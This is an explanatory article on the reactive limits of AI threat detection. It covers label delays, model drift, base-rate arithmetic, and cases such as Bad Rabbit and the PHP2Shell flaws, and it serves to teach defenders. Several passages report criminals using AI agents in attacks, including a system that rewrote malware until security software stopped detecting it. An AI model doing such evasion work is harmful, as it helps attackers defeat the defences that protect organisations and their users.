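# The reactive limits of AI threat detection: labelled incidents, model drift, attacks on confidence scores, and trust

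## How AI detection works in a security operations centre

AI threat detection uses trained software models to pick out attacks among the files, messages, logins and network connections that pass through an organisation's computers. The models serve a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches those computers, investigates warnings and responds to attacks. Most of the models learn from past incidents that a person or a trusted tool has labelled malicious or benign. Training adjusts the model until its output separates the two groups. This kind of detection is reactive because a model cannot learn from an attack until somebody has encountered and recognised it.

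### One file, from sensor to analyst

On 24 October 2017 a computer user in St Petersburg was tricked into downloading a program named FlashUtil.exe from a malicious website. The program looked like an update to the Flash media player but was new ransomware, software that locks a victim's files and demands payment. It soon became known as Bad Rabbit. The computer ran Windows Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program, and Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes what happened almost minute by minute.

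The antivirus program acted as the sensor, the component that records events on a machine or network. At 11:17 its scan found the file suspicious but was inconclusive, so the program sent a short description of the file to Microsoft's cloud service. Several models there also rated the file suspicious, though not strongly enough to block it. The antivirus program then locked the file and uploaded a copy. Within seconds a neural network classed the copy as malware with a probability of 81.6%. A number attached to a verdict in this way is called a confidence score. The ransomware ran because Microsoft had set the service to block files only at 90% or above, since a lower threshold would block more legitimate programs.

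Meanwhile the cloud service ran its own copy in a sandbox, an isolated machine where a suspicious program can do no harm, and logged the changes the program made. A neural network combined this log with the file's fixed properties and gave a score of 90.7%, just over the threshold for blocking. By then eight more people in Ukraine, Russia, Israel and Bulgaria had fallen victim. When a tenth customer downloaded the file at 11:31, fourteen minutes after the first, the service blocked it. The service could then block every further copy using only the file's hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Microsoft acknowledged that a customer who had chosen a more aggressive setting could have stopped the file on the first score.

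The case is old, but Microsoft's current documentation still describes the same order of steps. Small models on the device check the file first. The cloud service then checks the file's metadata (its hashes, its publisher's signature, the address it came from and the process that launched it), and after that the file is uploaded and run in a sandbox. Sometimes the file stays blocked until the cloud returns a verdict, and sometimes it can be opened while the analysis continues. An organisation that refuses to send samples loses the sandbox stage.

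Even when a detector blocks a file, someone still has to find out what happened on the machines where it ran, so the detector also issues an alert, a notice that an event may be an attack. Alerts from antivirus programs, network monitors and other tools flow into a security information and event management system (SIEM), a central store that analysts can search. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour. Tier-1 analysts perform triage, the first decision on each alert; tier-2 analysts investigate; and tier-3 analysts hunt for hidden threats and reconstruct attacks.

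In triage, a tier-1 analyst either escalates an alert or closes it. Escalating a harmless alert wastes a colleague's time, but if the analyst closes a real alert, it may receive no further review (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026, *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*).

### Signatures, classifiers and anomaly detectors

A signature is a fixed pattern, written in advance, that identifies a known attack, such as a file's hash, a string of bytes or a sequence of network requests. Bad Rabbit's hash became a signature at 11:31. Signatures are quick and reliable for attacks that analysts already know, but *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020) notes that each is specific to its target and can take an analyst considerable labour to write. The survey also cites a finding that 94% of the applications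 on a sample of 100 million machines were unique to a single machine. A list of known files will therefore cover few of the files a detector encounters.

Loosening a signature lets it match variants too, but it also produces more false alarms. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules in SOCs, found that rules which match a general characteristic of malicious behaviour significantly increase analysts' workload. Applying the study's design principles at a working SOC reduced the workload while keeping coverage.

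A supervised classifier learns its pattern from labelled examples. Engineers first turn each file into a list of numbers, called features. Static features come from the file itself, such as its size or the system functions it refers to. Dynamic features come from running the file, as in the sandbox above. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public dataset, holds features and labels for more than 3.2 million malicious and benign files. A model trained on such a collection can score a file that nobody has examined before, which an exact fingerprint cannot do.

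The labels limit what the classifier can learn, and they are slow to produce. Raff and Nicholas report that an expert can take around ten hours to characterise one malicious program. Researchers therefore often use the verdicts of commercial antivirus products through VirusTotal, a website that runs several dozen of them on any uploaded file. Under one popular rule, a file counts as malicious if more than 30% of the products flag it and as benign if none does, and researchers discard the rest. The resulting labels reflect what antivirus products already recognise. The discarded files are also likely to be the hardest and most important, so tests on the remainder overstate accuracy. Verdicts on new files can also shift for months before they settle, which is one of several reasons why classifiers lag behind new attacks.

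An anomaly detector needs no labelled attacks. It builds a statistical picture of normal activity for a user, machine or network and flags departures from it. Stefan Axelsson writes in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) that this approach could catch both unprecedented attacks and abuse of legitimate access, such as an intruder logging in with a stolen password. But much unusual activity is innocent, and an attacker who moves gradually may train the system to treat his behaviour as normal. In practice defenders combine all three methods and can use the output of one in another. For example, a classifier's score led to Bad Rabbit's hash being made into a signature.

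### Where language-model triage agents enter

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, have recently taken on part of the tier-1 analyst's work. A triage agent is a language-model system that gathers evidence about an alert and then proposes or makes the triage decision. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes the one in Google's security platform. By default, the agent waits five minutes after an alert appears so that late log entries can arrive. It searches the logs, compares hashes and addresses with records of known threats, and reconstructs which program launched which. It then returns a verdict of true or false positive, a confidence level and a written explanation, on average within about a minute.

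Microsoft's equivalent also acts on its verdict. For the alert types it supports, it resolves the alerts it classes as false alarms and leaves the rest open for a person. Such agents have spread fast. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows* (2026) reports a poll of 534 security and IT leaders in which 74% said they had deployed AI agents in their SOC, up from 36% in May. Only 30% of teams let the agents act with high or full autonomy. The pollster, Strike48, is a security vendor with an interest in the subject.

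These agents work downstream of the detectors, which is a separate issue from how often they close a real attack by mistake. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish between tools that generate alerts and tools that screen them. An agent that waits for alerts can discard a correct one or spare an analyst many false ones, but it will not investigate an attack that no detector flagged.

### Measuring a detector

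Any yes-or-no verdict on an event has four possible results. A true positive (TP) is an attack that the detector flags, and a false negative (FN) is an attack that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a benign event that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is a benign event that it lets pass. The standard measures are ratios of these counts:

- Recall, also called the true-positive rate or detection rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN).
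- The false-positive rate is the share of benign events that it flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged events that are attacks: TP / (TP + FP).
- F1 combines precision and recall in one number, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low whenever either of them is low.

Most detectors produce a score, and a decision threshold turns the score into a verdict. Microsoft's 90% bar was such a threshold. Lowering it raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so a single pair of these figures describes a detector at only one threshold. Whether a verdict scored 81.6% is right 81.6% of the time is a separate question, called calibration. Researchers can also make a detector look better than it is by choosing its threshold after they have seen the test data, which *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of research on industrial control systems, warns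 against. The review adds that detectors with similar F1 scores may differ substantially in how long they take to raise an alarm. For example, a count of final verdicts would record Bad Rabbit as a success and omit the fourteen-minute delay and the nine victims.

Recall is the hardest of these measures to establish in the field, because nobody has a full list of the attacks. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), compared four years of network alerts at a US supercomputing centre with the SOC's own reports on 11 successful attacks from the same period. Network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11. The team knew of those four from other evidence, and an attack that left no evidence would not have been counted.

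### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose an organisation's sensors record one million events a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector flags 99% of malicious events and 0.1% of benign ones. On average, it catches 9.9 of the ten malicious events. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 benign events, so analysts receive about 1,010 alerts a day, of which about ten are real. Precision is therefore about 1% and F1 about 0.02. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is 99.9%, but a detector that never raised an alert would score 99.999%.

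The cause is the base rate, the proportion of events that are attacks. *PhreshPhish* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of fraudulent websites, gives the general formula. With recall R, false-positive rate FPR and base rate r,

precision = (R × r) / (R × r + FPR × (1 − r)).

A fixed detector keeps its recall and false-positive rate as r changes, but its precision falls with r. On a test set that is half attacks, the detector in the example would show a precision of 99.9%. The same detector in the SOC manages 1%. Better recall hardly helps, since catching all ten attacks would still leave about 1,000 false alarms. What helps is a lower false-positive rate:

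| Benign events flagged | False alarms a day | Attacks caught a day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

Axelsson made this argument for intrusion detection in 2000. He imagined a small site that produced 1,000,000 log records a day and suffered two intrusions, each of which touched about ten records. Treating every ten records as one event gave him 100,000 events, two of them malicious. If a detector caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged one benign event in 100,000, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be. He concluded that such a system is limited more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to recognise attacks.

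Axelsson stated that his base rate was an assumption. Yang and colleagues supply measurements from one research institution with an unusually open network. Its SOC received between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day, and about 0.01% of them were connected to a successful attack. Most of the rest were not mistakes in the ordinary sense. About 49% were benign triggers, in which the rule correctly matched an event that had a legitimate business explanation, and at least 27% came from real attacks that failed. The SOC's precision was dismal if only successful attacks count as true positives, but tolerable if failed attacks also count.

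Two features of real operations make detection less difficult than the arithmetic suggests. First, alerts come in clusters. After one break-in at the same centre, the intruder's 1,069 login attempts against other machines produced 1,069 alerts, which an analyst can treat as one incident. An attack that involves many events also gives a detector many chances to catch it. Second, detection proceeds in stages, and each stage starts with a higher proportion of real attacks than the one before. If a second check passed 90% of the real alerts in the example and 5% of the false ones, precision would rise from 1% to about 15%, but the system would miss roughly one more attack a day. This assumes that the second check's errors are independent of the first's, which may not be true if both learned from the same labels.

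Any defence built on past incidents raises several questions. How long does a new attack go unrecognised, and which new attacks does a trained detector catch anyway? How fast does the detector's performance decay, and can monitoring and retraining keep up? What can an attacker do to its scores or to the tools that monitor it? Do language-model agents reduce these limits or share them, and how do analysts decide when to trust the output of these systems?

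## Why detectors wait for labelled incidents

Detection lag is the time between the first use of a new attack and the deployment of a detector updated to recognise it. For Bad Rabbit, it was fourteen minutes from the first download that Microsoft's sensors recorded, because detection relied on a sandbox and a file hash. A trained classifier usually takes longer to update because it needs labelled examples of the new attack.

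### From first use to deployment

The lag between a new attack and an updated detector spans six events. An attacker uses something new, a sensor records it, and a person or tool flags the record as suspicious. Someone then labels it malicious, engineers retrain the model, and the new version reaches the machines it protects.

How soon a sensor records an attack depends mainly on how widely the attacker spreads it. A mass scan of the internet reaches a monitored machine within hours or minutes, but a careful intruder can go unrecorded for much longer. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes an intruder who found about 19,000 firewalls exposed to the internet and narrowed them by country and software version to 240 targets, so most of the world's sensors had no chance of recording the campaign.

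A record has no effect until somebody suspects it. If no rule or model flags it, or an analyst closes the alert by mistake, the record may stay in the log forever.

Labelling is slow because few people can do it. If an expert needs ten hours to characterise a malicious program, 200 new ones a day would take 2,000 hours of work, or 250 analysts working eight-hour days. Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning (In) Security*, call the analyst a bottleneck in the learning process. The usual substitute, a combined verdict from antivirus products, is available only after the antivirus companies have recognised the threat and updated those products.

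If engineers retrain a detector on a weekly schedule, a finished label waits three and a half days on average for the next training run. A faulty update can block legitimate programs on every machine at once, so careful vendors add a final delay by testing each new version before they let it block anything.

### What each day of lag costs

Suppose attackers send out 200 new samples of a novel threat every day, and the existing detector catches 30% of them because they resemble older attacks. It misses the other 140. Suppose also that two days pass before anyone suspects a sample, ten more before its label settles, and two more for retraining and deployment. The number of misses before the update is

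200 × (1 − 0.30) × (2 + 10 + 2) = 1,960.

If n samples arrive each day and the old detector catches a share g of them, it misses n × (1 − g) × L samples over a lag of L days. The table varies one assumption at a time.

| Case | Caught before the update | Lag in days | Missed samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 30% | 2 + 10 + 2 = 14 | 1,960 |
| Labelling takes 5 days | 30% | 2 + 5 + 2 = 9 | 1,260 |
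| Labelling takes 19 days | 30% | 2 + 19 + 2 = 23 | 3,220 |
| The old detector generalises better | 55% | 14 | 1,260 |

Halving the labelling time prevents 700 misses, and so does a detector that catches 55% of the new samples by their resemblance to known ones, even if labelling gets no faster.

The calculation assumes that samples arrive at a steady rate, which overstates the benefit of faster labelling. If the attackers sent half of the same 2,800 samples in the first two days, before anyone suspected an attack, and spread the rest evenly over the next twelve, cutting the labelling time by five days would prevent only about 410 misses. The calculation also assumes that the updated detector catches everything, which no detector does.

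### How long a verdict takes to settle

Labelling may take longer than ten days. Ceschin and colleagues report a study by Marcus Botacin and others that followed VirusTotal's verdicts on two collections of malware for 30 consecutive days. The antivirus products took about 19 days to detect the majority of the threats. Vendors often give a new file a generic name at first and write more specific signatures later, so its label may not settle for 20 or 30 days.

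An industry figure from 2015 looks far better. *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015) quotes the security firm Damballa, which found that defenders detected 66% of malware within a day, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. The two measurements used different samples, so they can't be compared directly, but in both, some files took weeks to detect. Both may also be out of date, since antivirus products have changed a good deal since 2020.

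When verdicts change, they mostly shift toward malicious. Among the files that VirusTotal scanned more than once in Miller and colleagues' data, 29.6% gained at least five detections between their first and last scans, and only 0.25% lost five or more. Vendors would rather miss a malicious file than block a harmless one. An early malicious verdict is therefore fairly dependable, while an early benign one may only mean that nobody has looked closely at the file yet.

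Recent datasets are built to account for changing verdicts. *EMBER2024* took its labels from the latest verdicts at least 90 days after each file first appeared. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) collected two reports on each app, the first that VirusTotal holds and another from a forced re-analysis. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of more than a million Android apps for studying change over time, refreshed the old verdicts and tracked which had changed. It recommends continuing to do so because fixed labels can quickly become obsolete.

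Researchers can wait 90 days for labels, but a SOC that did so would be training on attacks at least 90 days old. It can label sooner by accepting fewer antivirus detections as proof of malware, but the labels will be less accurate. *MH-1M* (2025), another large Android dataset, reports that requiring more products to agree makes the labels more trustworthy but significantly lowers recall. A stricter rule also delays the label, because detections accumulate over weeks.

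### What late labels do to a detector

Miller and colleagues measured how much the delay weakens detection, and found a flaw in how researchers had been testing detectors. They used 1.1 million different programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014, and built an initial model from the first year's files. They then replayed the next eighteen months, training a new model each week and testing it on the following week's files. They took each file's final label from scans in early 2015, at least eight months after the last submission, and counted a file as malicious if four or more of 32 antivirus products flagged it.

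The paper then compares three ways of scoring the same detector. Cross-validation splits the files at random, so a model may train on files newer than the ones it is tested on. A stricter method trains only on files older than the test files but uses their 2015 labels. The strictest, which the paper calls temporal label consistency, also limits the labels to those that existed on the training date. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 91% of malicious files under the second method and 72% under the third. Random splitting inflated the result by about as much as the second method did, so putting the files in date order hardly helped without also limiting the labels by date.

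The 19 points come from a lag that the common test design had hidden. The paper describes how a piece of malware may evade every product until somebody identifies its first instance, and then be simple to detect. If the training set already has the right label on that first instance, the test skips the hard part, which is detecting the malware before anyone has identified it.

In tests, faster labelling improved detection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 76% of malicious files with the labels available at the time, 80% if the correct label arrived four weeks after each file appeared, 84% if it arrived after one week, and 92% with mature labels from the start. The one-week and four-week figures are upper bounds, because some real malware goes unnoticed for longer than that.

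Ceschin and colleagues found a steeper loss with another kind of model. They fed apps from AndroZoo, a large archive of Android programs, to an adaptive random forest, a set of decision trees that updates itself as each labelled example arrives. One version also had a drift detector, which looks for changes in the data and triggers an update. They then delayed each label by a chosen number of days. With no delay, the drift detector improved the results a lot. With a one-day delay, the version with the drift detector did worse than the version without it, and its precision fell to half its original level. By the time the drift detector triggered an update, the available labels came from before the change.

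A one-day delay in labels halved the precision of the detector that updated after every example, while Miller's detector, retrained weekly, lost eight points to a delay of a week. A model that updates after every example gains most from seeing near-copies of a file that somebody has just labelled. Even a short delay removes that advantage, which a model retrained weekly never had. The sizes of both losses are specific to their datasets, which are now old, but a detector's published score still means little unless the labels in the test were available on the training date.

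### Missed attacks never become labels

A delayed label eventually arrives. Some attacks never receive one, and their absence shapes the next model.

Each week, Miller and colleagues' training procedure labelled a file as malicious if the antivirus products agreed that it was, or if the current model scored it above a high threshold. A simulated human reviewer checked a limited number of the remaining files, and the rest went into the training data as benign. An attack was therefore labelled benign if the antivirus products missed it, the current model gave it a low score and it did not reach the reviewer. The next model learned to treat similar files as safe and would score them even lower, making a review less likely.

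*AndroTruth* (2025) takes its labels from technical reports by experts who analysed the malware. Because these labels do not depend on antivirus verdicts, they can be used to check those verdicts. More than 42 products detected even the least-detected samples of the Cookiethief family. Far fewer detected samples of the Gigabud family, and no product detected some of them. Under the popular rule that a file counts as benign when no product flags it, those undetected Gigabud samples would be labelled benign in a training set.

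If a security operations centre (SOC) trains a triage model on its analysts' past decisions about alerts, each attack that an analyst closed as a false alarm trains the model to close similar alerts. Tests on the same records will not reveal the problem because their labels contain the same mistakes, so measured recall can be very high even though the model misses those attacks.

A small amount of independent checking improves detection considerably. Ten reviews a day raised the detection rate of Miller's detector from 72% to 77%, and 80 a day raised it to 89%, close to the most that perfect labels could give. But the reviewers were simulated. The program supplied the verdict that antivirus products would reach months later, which assumes that a reviewer could reach it immediately. With simulated reviewers who recognised 90% of malicious files and wrongly flagged 5% of harmless ones, the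 rate was 82%. At ten hours per review, 80 reviews a day would take a hundred analysts, although deciding whether a file is malicious should take much less time than fully characterising it.

The choice of files to review mattered as much as the number. The team sent reviewers the files the model scored as most suspicious but not certainly malicious, because a "malicious" verdict on one of these would correct an error in the training data. Combined with the procedure's other two steps, this beat the standard method, which is to review the files nearest the decision threshold, by 17 percentage points at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

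### PHP2Shell, October 2026

The lag can be timed almost to the hour for PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. In August 2026 researchers at the security firms Calif and Wiz used AI to help find the two errors, which are in how PHP cleans up after a request that runs out of memory. Together they could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that the maintainers had known of the underlying issue for two years but did not at first see a cause for concern. They planned to publish fixes on 21 October, but word of the flaws got out the day before.

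Several companies were recording traffic at the time, some of them through decoys. A decoy, or honeypot, is a machine that looks like a real server but has no legitimate users, so any connection to it is worth investigating. CJ Moses of Amazon reported that one of the company's decoys had recorded an attempt four days before disclosure. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a small group of decoys, and Fastly's *PHP2Shell* draws on traffic through the company's web application firewall, a filter that inspects requests before they reach a website.

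| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 October | An Amazon decoy records an attempt from an anonymised address |
| 20 October, about 15:00 | The flaws' reference numbers circulate online without technical details |
| 20 October, about 20:00 | Calif publishes a video of its working attack by mistake |
| 20 October, 21:57 | The first request shaped like the attack reaches OffSeq's decoys |
| 21 October, 03:59 | Fastly records the first request from a tool named after the flaws |
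| 21 October, 14:00 | Scheduled release of the patches |
| 23–24 October | An intruder breaks into most of 24 firewalls |

The attempt of 17 October shows that systems can record an attack well before most defenders can recognise it. Amazon's decoy network, MadPot, logs more than 100 million connection attempts a day, according to Techzine, but only a few people knew at the time what this attack looked like. Amazon disclosed the attempt after the patches were released, and could not tell whether it would have worked on a real server.

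Infosecurity Magazine's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, a large network provider, who counted thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it and hundreds of thousands within two hours.

Labelling that traffic was harder than collecting it. The attack works by making a request fail at a precise moment, so it has no fixed text to search for. About a third of the requests that Fastly stored came from tools that described themselves as defensive checks. Defenders shared two signatures for the attack, but in the hour that Fastly examined, 98.6% of the matches for one and 99.9% for the other came from React2Shell, an older and unrelated campaign. A classifier trained on those matches would have learned to detect React2Shell instead.

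Experts also withdrew some of their findings. Sophos, a security company, reported a successful break-in at a customer but withdrew the report on 22 October after further analysis, according to ConsumerAffairs' *PHP security update*. Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, linked an attack on a European government agency to the flaws but retracted the link two days later, according to SC Media's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. The first solid proof of working attacks came from the researcher Adel Karimi. He set up decoy servers that were easy to take over, and they recorded 35 cases in which an attacker gained control.

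Deployment was the fastest step. Chik, in *A Defense-in-Depth Response to PHP2Shell*, writes that Akamai, which filters web traffic for other companies, had a new rule running worldwide by the time of disclosure. The rule only raised alerts at first, and after testing and tuning it began to block in less than four hours. Because a hand-written rule needs no training, it can be ready days before a retrained model, though some such rules go out of date quickly. Fastly expected this to happen within a day to signatures based on the names attack tools give themselves.

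The damage was smaller than people had feared. About three weeks after the patch, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. This is partly because the attack is difficult to carry out on a live server, but missing labels may also explain some of the gap. In Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild*, the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly said that confirmed compromises usually surface weeks or months later. Some may never surface, because one variant reads passwords from the server's memory and leaves no malicious file for investigators to find, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Patching PHP2Shell Was the Easy Part* describes.

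### Classifiers built after the case

Companies that run AI models face the same sequence when customers misuse them. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, reported on a criminal operation that used an AI agent to actively support its attacks. The company banned the accounts when it discovered the operation, then used examples from the case to build a classifier for that kind of activity, so the classifier could not have caught the operation itself.

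Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes the same order in cases from December 2025 to August 2026, with the company disrupting each operation and then using what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic had also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and it updated its classifiers to detect the highest-risk behaviour in that group. The group included only accounts that its existing safeguards and investigators had caught, so the update did not draw on any that escaped both.

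An existing classifier can expose a network that nobody has labelled. Hindustan Times' *Bioweapons research, election meddling and a Yemen-based missile cell* describes a case from the 2026 report in which such a classifier blocked a single request for help with a grant application on making a virus more dangerous. Anthropic traced the request to a reseller that served dozens of researchers from a country where the company offers no service, but the operator returned with new identities within days.

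### Ways to shorten the lag

Decoys shorten the wait for a first observation, and almost any contact with one is suspicious. AWS's *Amazon discovers APT exploiting Cisco and Citrix zero-days* describes an earlier case in which Amazon's decoys recorded attacks on a flaw in Citrix network equipment before its public disclosure. In October and November 2026, Amazon's decoys also captured requests from attackers' AI agents. Some contained the agents' working memory from live campaigns, which is a far richer record than a file. The weak point of decoys is coverage, because they attract attackers who try every address, and an intruder with a list of 240 chosen firewalls may never contact one. AWS acknowledges that attackers know of such systems and change their methods, so the decoys have to change as well. Simple decoys also cannot show whether an attack would have succeeded, only that it was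 attempted, as OffSeq says of its own. Elaborate decoys like Karimi's can, but they take more work to run.

Sharing information lets defenders skip some of the steps. Under an embargo, the people who find a flaw tell selected vendors before the public, so that protections are ready when the patch appears. OVHcloud's *php2shell* says that the hosting company's firewall was watching for attacks from the pre-announcement on, before the fixes came out. This works for flaws that defenders find first, but it depends on everybody keeping quiet. Akamai's *TLP Is Not a Suggestion* blames firms that raced to publish for the hours of exposure that others suffered. Shared signatures also spread errors as quickly as facts, as the React2Shell mix-up showed, and several of the network addresses on lists circulated for PHP2Shell belonged to ordinary home and mobile users.

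Automated analysis shortens the longest delay, the wait for a label. A sandbox verdict gave Microsoft a usable label for Bad Rabbit in minutes, without an analyst. Miller and colleagues' procedure went further by letting a confident model relabel files that antivirus products had missed. A model trained on its own labels risks reinforcing its own mistakes. Miller and colleagues cite an earlier study of a detector for malicious web scripts, which found that repeatedly retraining the detector on its own verdicts was not workable. Detectors still need some independent source of labels, whether a sandbox, a decoy or a person.

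Attackers can shorten their side of the cycle too. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Report Exposes Severe AI Misuse* (2026) describes a group whose AI-driven system noticed when security software caught its malware and rewrote the code until it was no longer detected. The value of faster labelling therefore depends on how quickly attackers change their code. If an attacker replaces a program every seven days and defenders need nine to update their detector, each update arrives after the attacker has stopped using the program it was trained on. The update then helps only as far as the new version resembles the old one.

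## Which new threats a trained detector can and cannot recognise

Some attacks that no detector has met before are easy to catch, and others pass unnoticed. The claim that AI detection is purely reactive overlooks this difference. In its short form the argument runs:

1. A supervised detector learns from labelled incidents.
2. A novel threat has no labelled incident.
3. Therefore a supervised detector misses novel threats.

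Both premises are true, the second by definition. But the conclusion follows only if an attack missing from the training data also looks unlike everything in it, and people who make the argument rarely state this premise.

### When an unseen attack looks familiar

Suppose a classifier adds up points for what a program does or contains, and flags any program that reaches 4. Its training has produced these weights:

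| Feature of the program | Points |
|---|---|
| Encrypts many files in a row | +4 |
| Deletes the machine's backups | +3 |
| Has no publisher's signature | +1 |
| Contains text typical of commercial software | −5 |

After the classifier is trained, a criminal group writes a ransomware program from scratch. The program is unsigned, encrypts files and deletes backups, so it scores 8 and the classifier flags it. Another group writes a new unsigned program that copies the passwords stored in a web browser. It scores 1 and passes, because none of the labelled incidents involved password theft and so the classifier has no weight for it. New ransomware still has to encrypt files, and the classifier already has a weight for that.

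Real detectors benefit from the same effect. In *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* (2024), Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues used files that the antivirus company Avast received in the second half of 2019. Every week they retrained a neural network on the previous four weeks' files and tested it on the next week's. With a threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files, the network generally caught more than 95% of the malware. A working detector would do worse, because the experiment left out the delay before new files are labelled. Still, most of each week's malware evidently resembled malware from the month before.

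Detectors also miss malware that isn't new. Some families in the study were hard to detect even though they barely changed, for example because their files resembled clean ones. A classifier labels a file by whether it looks more like the malicious or the benign examples in its training data, and the file's age affects that only indirectly.

### Four kinds of novelty

The least novel kind of new threat is a variant, a new version of a known malware family. Guldemir, Olukoya and Martínez-del-Rincón (2026), in *FARM*, trained a model on early samples of eight families of Windows malware and then gave it later samples of the same families. The model matched 81% of them to the right family overall. The results ranged from every sample of the Yuner family to 49% of the Upatre family, whose later versions had changed much more.

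A new malware family has no earlier labelled versions, but it often shares goals and methods with older malware. Microsoft's neural network, for example, came close to blocking Bad Rabbit before anyone had labelled a copy.

Guldemir and colleagues also tested their model on eight malware families left out of training. The model marks a sample as unfamiliar if it lies too far from every group of known samples. It marked 84% of the new samples, including 499 of 500 copies of the WannaCry ransomware, but only 20% of the Vobfus family. Vobfus often installs other malware, including two of the families in the training set, and the model placed it close to those two. When the researchers removed both families from the training set and retrained the model, Vobfus formed its own group.

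Vobfus was a failure for a tool that looks for novelty. Its resemblance to known malware would probably help a detector that only has to separate malicious files from benign ones, since files that look like known malware get high scores. The experiment did not test this because it included no benign files.

New techniques are harder for a trained detector to recognise. In 2024 criminals began to use a trick called ClickFix, in which a web page shows a false error message or a fake CAPTCHA and tells the visitor to paste a command into their computer and run it. Because the victim runs the command by hand, a classifier that inspects downloads and email attachments may have nothing to inspect at that point, however many labelled files it has learned from. A classifier that records which programs launch which others has a better chance of detecting the attack, because the pasted command often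 calls the same system tools that earlier attackers used.

The last kind is an attack on an unknown vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maintainers have not yet fixed or do not know about. An Amazon decoy recorded one such attack, the PHP2Shell request, on 17 October. Older traffic contains little that would train a classifier to recognise a request designed to make a server run out of memory at a precise moment. But an attacker who gets in still has to run commands, look for valuable data and send it out, and those steps resemble the ones taken after older break-ins.

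*Making AI Work for Cyber Defense* (Hoffman, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that a real attacker has to succeed in a series of steps. One model therefore need not catch every attack, as long as other defences catch what it misses. This approach fails when there are few steps to observe. For example, the variant of PHP2Shell that reads passwords from memory leaves no malicious file, and the intruder can then log in like any employee.

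### Sommer and Paxson's closed world

By 2010, machine learning had succeeded at recommending products and filtering spam, but few organisations used it to find network intrusions, despite years of research. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson (2010) tried to explain why in *Outside the Closed World*. Their main answer was that machine learning is much better at finding things similar to its training data than at finding new things that matter.

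A program that recognises handwritten letters is trained on examples of all 26. Its world is closed, meaning that the training data cover every category. A spam filter also has examples of both its categories, spam and legitimate mail. The intrusion detectors that Sommer and Paxson criticised were trained only on normal traffic and treated everything else as a possible attack. That works only if the examples of normal traffic are close to complete, and on a real network they never are. An analyst may also need an hour to dismiss a false alarm, whereas a shopper can ignore a poor book recommendation in a second.

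The paper argues from the nature of the task and a poor record of deployment, and it reports no experiment measuring how many new attacks a detector misses. It also criticises anomaly detection, but is fairly encouraging about classifiers, recommending machine learning for finding variations on known attacks. The paper therefore supports a narrower conclusion than that of the three-line argument. A classifier can recognise new members of a category it has learned, as with the ransomware above, but it has no category for the password thief. Language models may have more categories because they also learn from written descriptions of attacks.

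### What Cohen's proof rules out

Fred Cohen (1984), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can infect other programs by altering them to include a copy of itself, possibly modified. He proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it is a virus. People sometimes cite this result as proof that detectors must always lag behind attackers.

Suppose a procedure D always finishes and always correctly decides whether a program is a virus. We could then write a program C that runs D on C itself. If D returns "virus", C exits without infecting anything. If D returns "not a virus", C infects another program. Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist.

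David Chess and Steve White's *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (2000) describes a virus that no algorithm can detect in all its forms without also flagging some harmless program. Any general virus detector will therefore miss some viruses, raise some false alarms or leave some cases undecided.

The theorem does not establish how many files a detector must get wrong. A detector could be wrong about C and right about every file anyone ever downloads. The theorem applies equally to old and new viruses, and to trained models, hand-written rules and experts who follow a fixed procedure, so it cannot explain why detection has to wait for labels.

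The easier question of whether a program infects another within ten minutes on a particular machine is decidable, because a sandbox can run the program for that long and record the result. A virus that waits eleven minutes will pass that test, so detection depends in practice on how long defenders can run the program and how realistic they can make the sandbox.

### Anomaly detection as an escape

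An anomaly detector needs no labelled attacks, but it detects unusual activity, which is not always malicious. It can therefore flag harmless activity that is unusual and miss attacks that look normal.

Consider an organisation with 10,000 employees that tracks 20 measures for each one, such as login times and the volume of data sent. Its detector flags any value that normal behaviour produces on only one day in a thousand. With no attacker anywhere, it will still produce

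10,000 × 20 × 0.001 = 200

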